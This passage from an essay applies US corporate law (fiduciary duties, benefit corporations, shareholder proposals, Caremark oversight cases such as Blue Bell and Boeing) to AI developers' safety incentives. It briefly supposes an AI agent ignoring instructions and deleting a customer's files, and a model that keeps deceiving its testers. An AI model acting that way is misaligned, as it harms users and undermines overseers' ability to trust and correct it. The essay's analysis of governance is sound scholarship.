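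Personal liability seems to matter as well. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when a failed bank could cost its managers their own money. States were passing laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after such a law had less to lose than one who had married before it.

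Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Men who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age, but those differences would less easily explain why the effects were larger where liability fell more.

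An AI company's founders may hold much of their wealth in its shares, so a disaster could cost them a fortune, but limited liability protects everything else they own. A founder who has already sold shares worth billions of dollars would ordinarily keep that money if the company later failed.

### When the bill comes late or never

The American chemical company DuPont was large and far from bankruptcy when it polluted the drinking water around one of its plants in West Virginia. From 1951 to 2013, it released PFOA, or C8, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026, first circulated in 2017), Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from lawsuits to work out whether the pollution had been profitable for DuPont.

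By 1984, people at DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 the company had moved women out of the unit that used PFOA, for fear of birth defects, but had not told the public. By 1984 it had also found the chemical in local tap water. At a meeting that year, its executives could decide to stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or keep using it and do nothing about the waste. They chose the third option, and the company later doubled production.

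Shapira and Zingales estimated the value of each option in 1984 dollars. Giving up PFOA would have cost about $1.1 billion in profit. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all. The pollution did at least $369 million of harm, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people near the plant and ignoring environmental damage. If the incinerator had worked, its benefits would have been about twenty times its cost, close to the ratio for the imaginary AI safeguard.

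The calculation was different for DuPont's owners because the company began paying large penalties only in 2017, 33 years after the meeting. Given what money could earn over those years, a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was equivalent to about $100 million in 1984. Doing without the incinerator saved $18.8 million, so polluting was profitable if the chance of being caught and punished was below about 19%.

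Nobody knows how likely the executives thought punishment was. Shapira and Zingales think the chance they had in mind was hardly above 19%, because the company's eventual punishment depended on a series of unlikely events. They also reject the idea that the executives failed to see the danger, since insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But a memo about the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, and Shapira and Zingales accept that the effects were uncertain. The study makes a strong case that a company out for profit could have chosen to pollute, but gives much weaker evidence that anyone at DuPont calculated that pollution would be profitable. It also covers a single case, chosen because DuPont was respected and might have been expected to behave well, so it cannot show how often pollution is profitable.

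Shavell's formula therefore needs Coffee's allowance for the chance of escaping punishment, and a further reduction for delay. The owners with $1.5 trillion at stake, for whom the AI safeguard was worth $7.5 billion, would refuse to spend even $1 billion on it if there were less than a 13% chance that a disaster would ever cost them that stake. For some disasters the chance would be much higher. If a developer's own AI agents publicly attacked a power grid, the developer's customers and the government might destroy its value long before a court did. The chance would be lower for an engineered disease if investigators could not tell which model, if any, had helped to make it.

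Delay may be less of a problem in AI. By the time PFOA made the news, the DuPont executives of the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the coverage. If an AI disaster comes within a few years, most of the people responsible will still be in their jobs, with reputations and shares to lose. But AI developers control information much as DuPont did. DuPont knew far more about its chemical than outsiders did and had good reason not to learn more. AI developers run many of the tests that could reveal a danger, and Shapira and Zingales point out that heavier penalties may give a company more reason to suppress what it knows.

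### Nuclear plants that did not become less safe

Evidence from nuclear power, however, suggests that a stronger profit motive does not always make companies less safe. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, on several measures of safety. The sold reactors became safer and also generated more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

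The likely reason is that outages became expensive for the owners. A regulated utility can often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers. A company that sells power in a competitive market earns nothing from an idle reactor, while most of its costs continue. If a fault can lead to a shutdown, the owners have reason to prevent it even if they care nothing about the people living nearby. The same incentive could have made them put off repairs that required a shutdown, but Hausman's results suggest that any harm from such delays did not outweigh the benefits.

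This evidence counts against the view that the pursuit of profit always makes a dangerous business more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because no American power reactor melted down in those years and the safety data could only capture lesser problems. Federal inspectors also watched both groups of reactors and could order a shutdown, which helped make carelessness expensive.

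AI would resemble nuclear power if the precautions that prevent a catastrophe also prevented frequent, costly failures. Some precautions probably do both. An AI agent that ignores its instructions may delete a customer's files long before it does anything worse, so training it to be more obedient also helps to sell it. Security that keeps a dangerous model away from criminals also keeps it away from competitors. If Anthropic had to stop selling its models for two weeks, it would lose roughly $2.6 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate and still owe most of its computing bills. If a government could suspend a model after a minor warning, developers would therefore have a reason to be careful much like the one reactor owners have.

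Other dangers come without such warning. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may work perfectly for every paying customer until someone uses it in an attack. Preventing such an attack earns the company little in the meantime, and a model that refuses too many questions about viruses will annoy biologists who have good reasons to ask them.

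## What directors owe shareholders and what shareholders can demand

A board could still pay for a safeguard that earns the company little or nothing. Hinton and Bakan think the law is an obstacle because it requires directors to put shareholders' profits first. Two court cases often cited for this view leave directors more freedom than people usually suppose.

### Henry Ford's dividends and craigslist's culture

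In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had far more cash than it needed, and Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped its special dividends. He wanted to build a huge new plant, hire more workers and cut the price of his cars. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the shares and had started a rival company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), Michigan's supreme court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million and declared that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) remarks that people have both praised and condemned the decision for putting this so plainly.

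In a part of the ruling that gets less attention, the court let Ford build his plant and would not interfere with his prices, since judges are not business experts. Ford hurt his own case by talking about spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible, when he could have argued that cheap cars would attract more buyers.

The second, more recent case comes from Delaware. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, together with the auction company eBay, which bought 28.4% in 2004. After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster used their control of the board to weaken eBay's position. They changed the election rules so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself, adopted a poison pill, and issued new shares on terms that diluted eBay's stake. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public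 service.

In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the election rules but cancelled the other two measures (summarised by the law firm Potter Anderson in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*). The court held that directors of a for-profit company may pursue other aims only if doing so eventually brings value to shareholders. Another law firm's note, Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), concludes that people who want to run a company as a hobby should not take money from investors who do not share that hobby.

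But the judge did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements. The company kept giving away a service it could have sold for a great deal of money, and lost only the measures it had used against a fellow shareholder. In both cases the people in control had squeezed a minority owner and openly given reasons other than profit. An AI developer that delays a model for everyone's safety, and explains that an accident would be bad for business, is in a much stronger position than either company.

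### How much a court lets directors give up

When a shareholder complains that directors wasted money, a court normally applies the business judgment rule. The court asks whether the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. If so, it upholds the decision as long as it can find some rational business purpose, without judging whether the directors were right.

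Courts have sometimes supplied a business reason for a director's decision themselves. In the 1960s Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games, which made money for other teams. A shareholder alleged that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood than about profit. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court dismissed the case, reasoning that a decline in the neighbourhood might keep spectators away and reduce the value of the stadium.

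For an AI company, this covers almost any realistic spending on safety. Directors could defend the $1 billion safeguard, which was worth only $0.5 billion to owners with $100 billion at stake, by saying that it would reassure customers, help recruit engineers or make harsh regulation less likely. Any of these might be worth another $0.5 billion, and a judge would not try to work out whether it was. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss concludes that fear of lawsuits by profit-minded shareholders is largely overstated, even on a strict reading of Delaware law. He adds that start-ups can ask investors to promise not to sue, and that in Silicon Valley a reputation for suing founders hurts an investor's business.

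Delaware's courts have also let companies give money away. Laster cites *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), which upheld a charitable gift because the directors rationally believed it would benefit the company. The judge took the limit on tax-deductible gifts, then 5% of a company's income, as a rough guide to what was reasonable. Safety spending is easier to defend than charity because it concerns the company's own product.

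The rule also protects reckless directors. If a well-informed board with no conflict of interest decides that the profit justifies a 1% chance of disaster, a shareholder will struggle to show that the decision was irrational. A board can also hear its safety team's advice and reject it. Directors have a separate duty to watch for serious legal and safety problems, but that duty does not determine how much lawful risk they should accept.

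### When the company is for sale

Directors lose most of this freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash. In 1985 two buyers competed for Revlon, a cosmetics maker that had recently issued notes to its shareholders in exchange for some of their shares. Its board favoured the private equity firm Forstmann Little, at $57.25 a share, partly because the firm promised to support the price of the notes. Delaware's supreme court held that this was disloyal. The directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price", and should not have protected noteholders at the shareholders' expense.

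Suppose an ordinary AI corporation is for sale, and a careful buyer offers $100 billion in cash while a reckless one offers $105 billion in cash. If both offers are equally likely to go through, the board has to prefer the reckless buyer. Before the auction, it could have refused to sell on the ground that the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent. Before putting the company on the market, a safety-minded board therefore needs to think about who might end up owning its models. A controlling shareholder can usually prevent such a sale by declining to sell its shares.

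### Profit as the only end

Lawyers who agree on the outcomes of these cases still disagree about what directors' duty is. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in articles of 2012 and 2015 that directors must treat shareholders' welfare as their only end, and may help workers or neighbours only as a means to it. As Laster recounts, Strine was attacking comfortable illusions, not defending pollution. He found it odd that people express shock when a profit-seeking company does no more for safety than its regulators require, and he wanted stronger regulation. Since leaving the bench, he has been more sympathetic to changing company law itself.

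The American law professor Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors have no such duty. She said that the famous sentence in Dodge was a passing remark the court didn't need to reach its result, and that the business judgment rule lets directors pursue other aims. The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge made a more careful case in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005). He argued that managers have always had some discretion to give up profit for the public good, because the rule stops judges from second-guessing them, and this creates discretion whether or not anyone intends it. He also thought the discretion was useful, since managers meet the people their decisions affect and feel social and moral pressure that distant shareholders escape.

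The main support for Strine's reading is what Delaware's judges have repeatedly written, including in the eBay case, but Stout and Elhauge come closer to describing what those judges do. The two readings differ when a director admits that a safety measure will cost shareholders money even in the long run. Strine would call adopting the measure a breach of duty, while Elhauge would allow it within reason. Directors with competent lawyers seldom make that admission, and they seldom need to when the measure guards against a disaster that could destroy the company.

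The board of an ordinary corporation may spend heavily on safety, hold back a model or turn away customers if it can give an honest reason connected with the company's future. It does not have to do so unless some other law requires it. Hinton is right that company law does little to stop a board that wants to maximise profit at the public's expense, but wrong that the law compels companies to do this.

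Directors may not deliberately break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. Laster writes that Delaware law rejects the view, held by some Chicago-school economists and lawyers, that a fine is a price a company might sensibly choose to pay, and quotes Strine's line that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". If a statute required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, a board that knowingly skipped the tests would be disloyal to the company, even if the fine were trivial. A shareholder could then sue the directors on the company's behalf, so legislation can have some effect even when its penalties are too small to deter anyone.

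### What a public benefit corporation changes

The charter of a Delaware public benefit corporation names one or more public benefits, which the directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. These directors do not have to justify every precaution as profitable. They can also weigh the public's interests when they sell the company, so they could accept a lower offer from a careful buyer over a higher one from a reckless buyer.

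The statute does not fix how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors satisfy their duty to balance these interests if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that releases a dangerous model after an hour's sincere discussion of the public's interests may well meet this test, and so may a board that withholds it.

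Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a private developer worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. For Anthropic, the $2 million minimum is about 24,100 shares at the offering price, which a charity or a moderately rich person could afford. Shareholders who sued would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to balance at all, or had done so absurdly.

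People harmed by the company cannot sue on this basis. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty merely because the company affects them or its charter promises them a benefit. One argument for this rule is that almost everyone has an interest in what a frontier developer does. If all of them could sue, patients who wanted a new medical model sooner and neighbours who wanted it stopped could both take the board to court. But the rule leaves enforcement to shareholders, most of whom bought their shares to make money.

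McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider the form weak for this reason. It relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, which in their view do not stop a company from using the public as a pretext. Delaware requires a report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders. A company can also give up the status, which in Delaware has normally taken only a simple majority of the votes since 2020, where the law once required two thirds.

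Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law. The company seems to have dropped the status quietly. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had done so by May 2024, when Musk was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. The episode suggests that the status lasts only while the people with the votes want it, unless somebody else can veto the change.

### An investor who owns a piece of everything

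Some shareholders have a financial reason to care about the harm a company does to others. Pension and index funds own small pieces of thousands of companies, so they lose money when one company damages the rest. Their interests can differ greatly from those of investors who own only that company. In an example with invented figures, an AI developer is worth $1.1 trillion and all other listed companies are worth a total of $80 trillion. Releasing a risky model would add $100 billion to the developer's value, but it would also create a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the developer and a quarter of the value of all the other companies.

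| | Founder with 10% of the developer and nothing else | Fund with 1% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $110 billion | $211 billion |
| Expected loss | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Overall | Gains $8.9 billion | Loses $1.1 billion |

The fund should vote against the release out of self-interest, and it should also want rival developers to stop racing. If it owned equal stakes in North and South, the two competitors described earlier, it would want each to install the safeguard whatever the other did. When North waits, South's $10 billion gain would offset North's $10 billion loss, so the safeguard would always leave the fund better off.

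This argument is promising because it doesn't depend on investors having moral motives, but its reach is limited. The fund counts only harm that reduces share prices. It would have little reason to consider the deaths of people who produce and buy little, or harm that comes after its clients have retired. The fund also weighs benefits, so if it expects AI to make every other company more productive, it may want faster development than the developer's own founder does. And an investor who owns all the competitors profits if they stop competing on price. Laster takes this last objection from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who call it the "dark side" of asking companies to serve diversified owners.

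### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a veteran shareholder activist, tried to turn the argument into a legal duty by suing Meta's directors, its former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and Mark Zuckerberg as an officer and controlling shareholder. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that promotes this approach to investing, supported the lawsuit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

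McRitchie argued that because directors owe duties to stockholders, and sensible stockholders diversify, directors must run the company for diversified investors, whose returns roughly follow the whole economy. He alleged that Meta instead kept people on its platforms at the expense of teenagers' mental health, public debate and vaccination. He also alleged that the directors had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg's fortune was in Meta shares, and even outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth, while institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of the publicly traded shares. If the judge had agreed, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were fair to investors in the economy as a whole.

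Meta's directors argued that the law required them to run the company for Meta's benefit, and in April 2024 Laster agreed and dismissed the case. Delaware's supreme court had always said that directors owe duties to the company and *its* stockholders, meaning people only in their capacity as owners of that company. His best evidence was the Revlon case. Many of the noteholders whom Revlon's board tried to protect were almost certainly shareholders too, but the supreme court did not let the directors consider what those people owned besides their shares.

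He also thought changing the law would be unwise. He accepted that harm to outsiders was a serious problem and the strongest part of McRitchie's case, but thought state company law was "the wrong tool for the job". Delaware is a small state that competes for companies, so firms that disliked strict duties could incorporate elsewhere. SpaceX had moved from Delaware to Texas two months before he ruled, though over a different dispute. He preferred regulation, which company law supports by forbidding directors to break the rules.

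Laster left companies two ways to take harm to society into account. First, directors may consider such harm when it bears on the company's own future, and he wrote that they should, because a company that becomes a pariah will not create lasting value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) warns that his broad wording may obscure how free boards are to reduce such harm. Second, founders can write a different duty into the charter. Laster drafted a clause limiting a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole, and said that a shareholder could ask a court to declare acts outside such a limit void. An AI developer could use a similar clause to bar itself from a particular kind of work. But somebody with control has to want the clause, so it would mostly bind companies already inclined to be careful.

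Even if McRitchie had won, the ruling might not have done much about catastrophic AI risk. Judges would have had to decide whether a new model was good or bad for the whole economy, weighing large and likely benefits against a disaster of unknown probability. Directors could have found respectable experts to support either answer.

### What shareholders have asked AI companies for

Shareholders who cannot sue can still put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. An investor can do this at most listed companies after holding $2,000 of shares for three years. The proposals are usually advisory, so a board may ignore one that wins, though most are reluctant to.

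AI became a regular subject of shareholder proposals in 2024. The table gives approximate results for four proposals from that year. The last column estimates support among shareholders other than the founders, assuming the founders voted against. The estimates for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon are minimums, because some of those other shareholders do not vote.

| Company | Request | Share of all votes | Votes held by founders | Support among the rest |
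|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17% | 61% | At least 44% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 18% | 50% | At least 36% |
| Amazon | Board committee on AI | 10% | 10% | At least 11% |
| Microsoft | Report on where it gets its AI training data | 36% | Very few | 36% |

Zuckerberg owns 13.6% of the company, according to Laster's opinion. If each of his shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carry one, he has about 61% of the votes. A proposal that every other shareholder supported would get about 39% and fail if he opposed it.

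Founders' extra votes are only part of the explanation. Nobody controls Amazon or Microsoft this way, and the proposals there failed because most ordinary shareholders opposed them. Those shareholders include the giant index funds that, on the diversified-investor argument, have the most to lose. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock supported about 4% of the environmental and social proposals it voted on, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Fund managers compete mainly on cost, so they gain little by studying each vote, and Republican politicians had attacked them for backing such proposals. Some proposals were also poorly designed or asked for information that the company already published. None of the four proposals in the table concerned engineered pandemics or loss of control, so the results are weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on catastrophic risk.

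A founder's votes can even keep a subject off the ballot. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set thresholds under which a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders have already voted on it three times in five years and it won less than 25% of the latest vote. That percentage is of all votes, including the founder's. At Meta a proposal needs about 64% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control to reach 25% of the total, so the company can leave a proposal off the ballot for several years even if most independent shareholders support it.

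Recent changes have made shareholder proposals and lawsuits harder still. In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it easier for companies to exclude a proposal about a social issue unless the issue matters to their own business, which works against proposals about harm to outsiders. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop reviewing most exclusions for the next annual-meeting season, so companies would largely decide for themselves. A 2025 Texas law lets many listed companies based there require a proposer to hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes. Another Texas law allows the 3% minimum that SpaceX has adopted for shareholder lawsuits. Delaware, also in 2025, narrowed the internal documents that shareholders can inspect and made it harder to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder. These measures shut out serious proposals, although their defenders argue, sometimes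 correctly, that activists with tiny holdings were wasting companies' time.

### Meta's shareholders and the states' lawsuit

Meta's record on child safety can be used to compare shareholder pressure with outside force. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published articles based on internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. According to one article, Meta's researchers had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

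Shareholders responded at the 2022 annual meeting with four proposals about harm to users and society, including one on mental health. The board opposed all four and pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie noted that the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. Shareholders kept filing proposals on child safety, and in 2024 one that asked for targets and yearly reports won about 18% of the total vote and at least 46% of the votes that Zuckerberg did not hold. McRitchie's lawsuit had failed a month earlier.

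State governments had more success. In 2023 a group of them sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its platforms to be addictive to children, illegally collected data from those under 13 and misled the public about the dangers. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and Meta settled eight days later, still denying the allegations. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that the company put the cost at up to $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. The states put it at $17.1 billion. *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (Georgia Attorney General's office, 2026) calls the settlement the largest state consumer protection one outside the tobacco cases of the 1990s.

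Shareholders had mostly asked for reports, whereas the states obtained changes to the product. The changes listed in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing minors how many "likes" a post has. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may take concerns straight to the attorneys general. When the states announced the terms, a court still had to approve them.

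The payments alone may not deter a company of Meta's size. Earlier in 2026 a New Mexico jury decided against Meta in a separate child-safety case, and PC Gamer's *Meta to pay $375 million for 'thousands' of children's safety violations* puts the penalty at 0.19% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which implies revenue of nearly $200 billion. Spread over ten years, even the full $18 billion is about 0.9% of that revenue a year. If Zuckerberg still owns 13.6% of the company, he bears about $2.4 billion of the $18 billion. Other shareholders, including those who had voted for the child-safety proposals, bear the rest. The limits on teenagers' use could cost Meta more than the payments do.

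Meta is a favourable case for shareholders, because child safety threatened the company's finances as well as its users. Nearly half of the outside votes supported them, but they still could not persuade the founder. The states also had advantages that they might lack against an AI developer: leaked documents, many identifiable users, and a harm that was still happening at the time of the trial, which a settlement could reduce. Even so, nearly five years passed between the newspaper articles and the settlement.

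The terms also deal with competition, which no vote at Meta's annual meeting could have done. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap agree to similar steps, the daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and Meta pays more. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the link between the payment and rivals' conduct as an apparent attempt to limit the harm to Meta if the others don't join. Meta's chief legal officer publicly urged the other platforms to follow, since a company that has accepted a costly rule has good reason to want its rivals to accept it too.

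## The board's duty to watch for danger

McRitchie sued Meta's directors over how they had chosen to run the company, but shareholders can also sue directors for failing to notice problems. Under the oversight duty, directors must set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to them and act on the warnings they receive. A shareholder enforces this duty by suing on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, so any money the directors or their insurers pay goes to the company.

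If an AI developer's model is dangerous, the staff who test it will probably be the first to learn this. The oversight duty could give directors a personal reason to find out what those staff know.

### From kickbacks to ice cream

Lawyers usually call this the Caremark duty, after an American healthcare company that paid doctors for referring patients to it, which federal law prohibited. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the crime. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders no money, because he thought their case was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about lawbreaking reaches them. He called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

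Delaware's supreme court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Employees of the bank AmSouth had failed to report suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court said directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. AmSouth's directors won because they had done neither.

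Either breach requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so shareholders find the claim hard to prove. The court classed such bad faith as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not let charters do so for disloyalty.

The claim became a more serious threat in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about a listeria outbreak at the Texan ice cream maker Blue Bell. The bacterium killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Strine set out what a shareholder had alleged. Inspectors found condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in 2009 and another drip at the same plant a year later. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Its managers knew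 about the tests, but the board did not discuss the problem until February 2015, two days after the first recall. Before then, the board's minutes mentioned sanitation only once, to record that an audit had gone well.

A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals and outside auditors, and its managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The supreme court reversed that decision. In Strine's view, the manuals and audits showed that managers followed some procedures, but not that the directors had made any effort to hear about food safety. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" because the company sold almost nothing but ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it.

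The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the directors were liable. Getting that far gives shareholders access to more evidence and often leads to a settlement. It is difficult because the claim belongs to the company, and directors normally decide whether a company sues. A shareholder must show, with specific facts, that too many of the directors could not make that decision impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The gaps in Blue Bell's minutes supplied some of those facts. Under Delaware's 2025 limits on inspecting company documents, shareholders can still see minutes, but emails are harder to get.

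### Boeing before and after it had a safety committee

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to a case brief, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, new software had pushed the planes' noses down in response to a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or regulators. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and did not require managers to report on it. Many of the directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise. The shareholders also said that, after the first crash, the board accepted managers' assurances and treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem.

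In September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let the case proceed on both claims, that the board had no real system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers, rather than the directors, paid this to Boeing, and it was worth about 40 cents a share before lawyers' fees. The victims' families got nothing from the settlement, although Boeing had separately agreed with the Justice Department to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, most of it to airlines.

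The settlement also changed how Boeing's board worked. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and a safety organisation that reported to the committee. The company promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, arguing that a company that promised reforms and then failed again deserved stricter treatment. *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this theory as an opportunity to expand directors' liability.

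Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the new case. The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with reports to the board about inexperienced workers, faulty parts, debris left in aircraft and other problems, and called them red flags. Zurn agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She thought most of the reports were routine updates on general risks or concerned problems unrelated to the missing bolts.

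One problem was that employees sometimes certified unfinished work as complete. Managers told the board about new training and other remedies in 2022, but reported in 2023 that these had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn concluded that the board was not obliged to step in because managers were working on the risk. By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer would probably not be liable if they heard every few months that a model still sometimes deceived its testers and that staff were trying to fix it, even if the deception never became less frequent.

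A good argument for her decision is that directors would ask for fewer safety reports if shareholders could use those reports against them. But the decision also lets boards be very careless without being liable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on* Bad Faith stresses that even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough for liability. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026), whose firm represented Boeing and the directors, advise boards to keep records of their safety work, partly because these help to defeat lawsuits.

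The safety committee did not prevent a basic failure on the factory floor, though Boeing might have had more accidents without it. After the accident, the government acted much faster than shareholders could. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded 171 aircraft within hours, and 19 days after the accident it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The shareholders waited more than two and a half years to learn that they had lost.

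### A dangerous model that is legal to train

Makers of aircraft and ice cream have to obey detailed safety laws, but the oversight duty is much weaker when a danger is legal. Another Delaware ruling, which Zurn quotes, calls business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks "black and white." Citigroup, an American bank, lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), and its shareholders accused the directors of ignoring signs that the market was collapsing. In 2009 the Delaware judge William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. Taking risks is part of a bank's business, and he thought a judge looking back could hardly tell whether directors had misjudged a risk or had just been unlucky.

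The courts have applied this distinction to crimes by outsiders too. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, an American company whose customers included government agencies. Shareholders sued, and in 2022 a Delaware judge held that directors may decide how much effort to put into preventing crimes by third parties, unless a law says otherwise. An AI developer could therefore argue that it was free to decide how well to protect a model from thieves and how much to do to stop customers from using the model to plan an attack.

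If no law forbids a release, the business judgment rule protects a board that hears its safety team's warning of a catastrophe and approves the release anyway. The oversight duty gives shareholders almost no further basis for a lawsuit, because the board had a reporting system and paid attention to its reports.

A shareholder's best reply would be that the board must also act on clear warnings of disaster to the company. Zurn describes a red flag as a sign that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which seems to cover some dangers that break no law. But she also quotes a 2024 decision that requires obvious and serious legal violations. The judge in the SolarWinds case said that no Delaware court had yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might. A board that knowingly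 took a large chance of killing millions of people might be such a case. But the company itself must face the trauma, so the argument would not help much with an engineered disease that nobody could trace to the company's model.

Lawyers may advise boards to do more than the duty strictly requires. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) recommends that a board look broadly at its company's significant risks and design its reporting around them. Anthropic sells little besides AI, so the risk of a dangerous model is as central to its business as the risk of listeria was to Blue Bell's. A cautious lawyer would tell its directors to ask for regular reports on dangerous capabilities, even if no court has required them. Following this advice would make directors more likely to know about a danger, but the advice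 does not cover how they should respond to it.

If a statute requires safety measures and the company breaches it, the board's failure to find out or respond becomes a question of legal compliance. A Californian law passed in 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

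The strongest claim would be against directors who deliberately broke the law. After an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia coal mine in 2010, shareholders of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, alleged that the chief executive had knowingly broken mine safety laws to save money and that the board had let him. A Delaware judge later described this as making "a business out of breaking the law".

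The table shows how a Delaware court would probably treat five situations at an AI developer.

| Situation | Can shareholders' oversight claim go ahead? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires safety tests, but the board has no way of hearing about them | Probably yes | Blue Bell |
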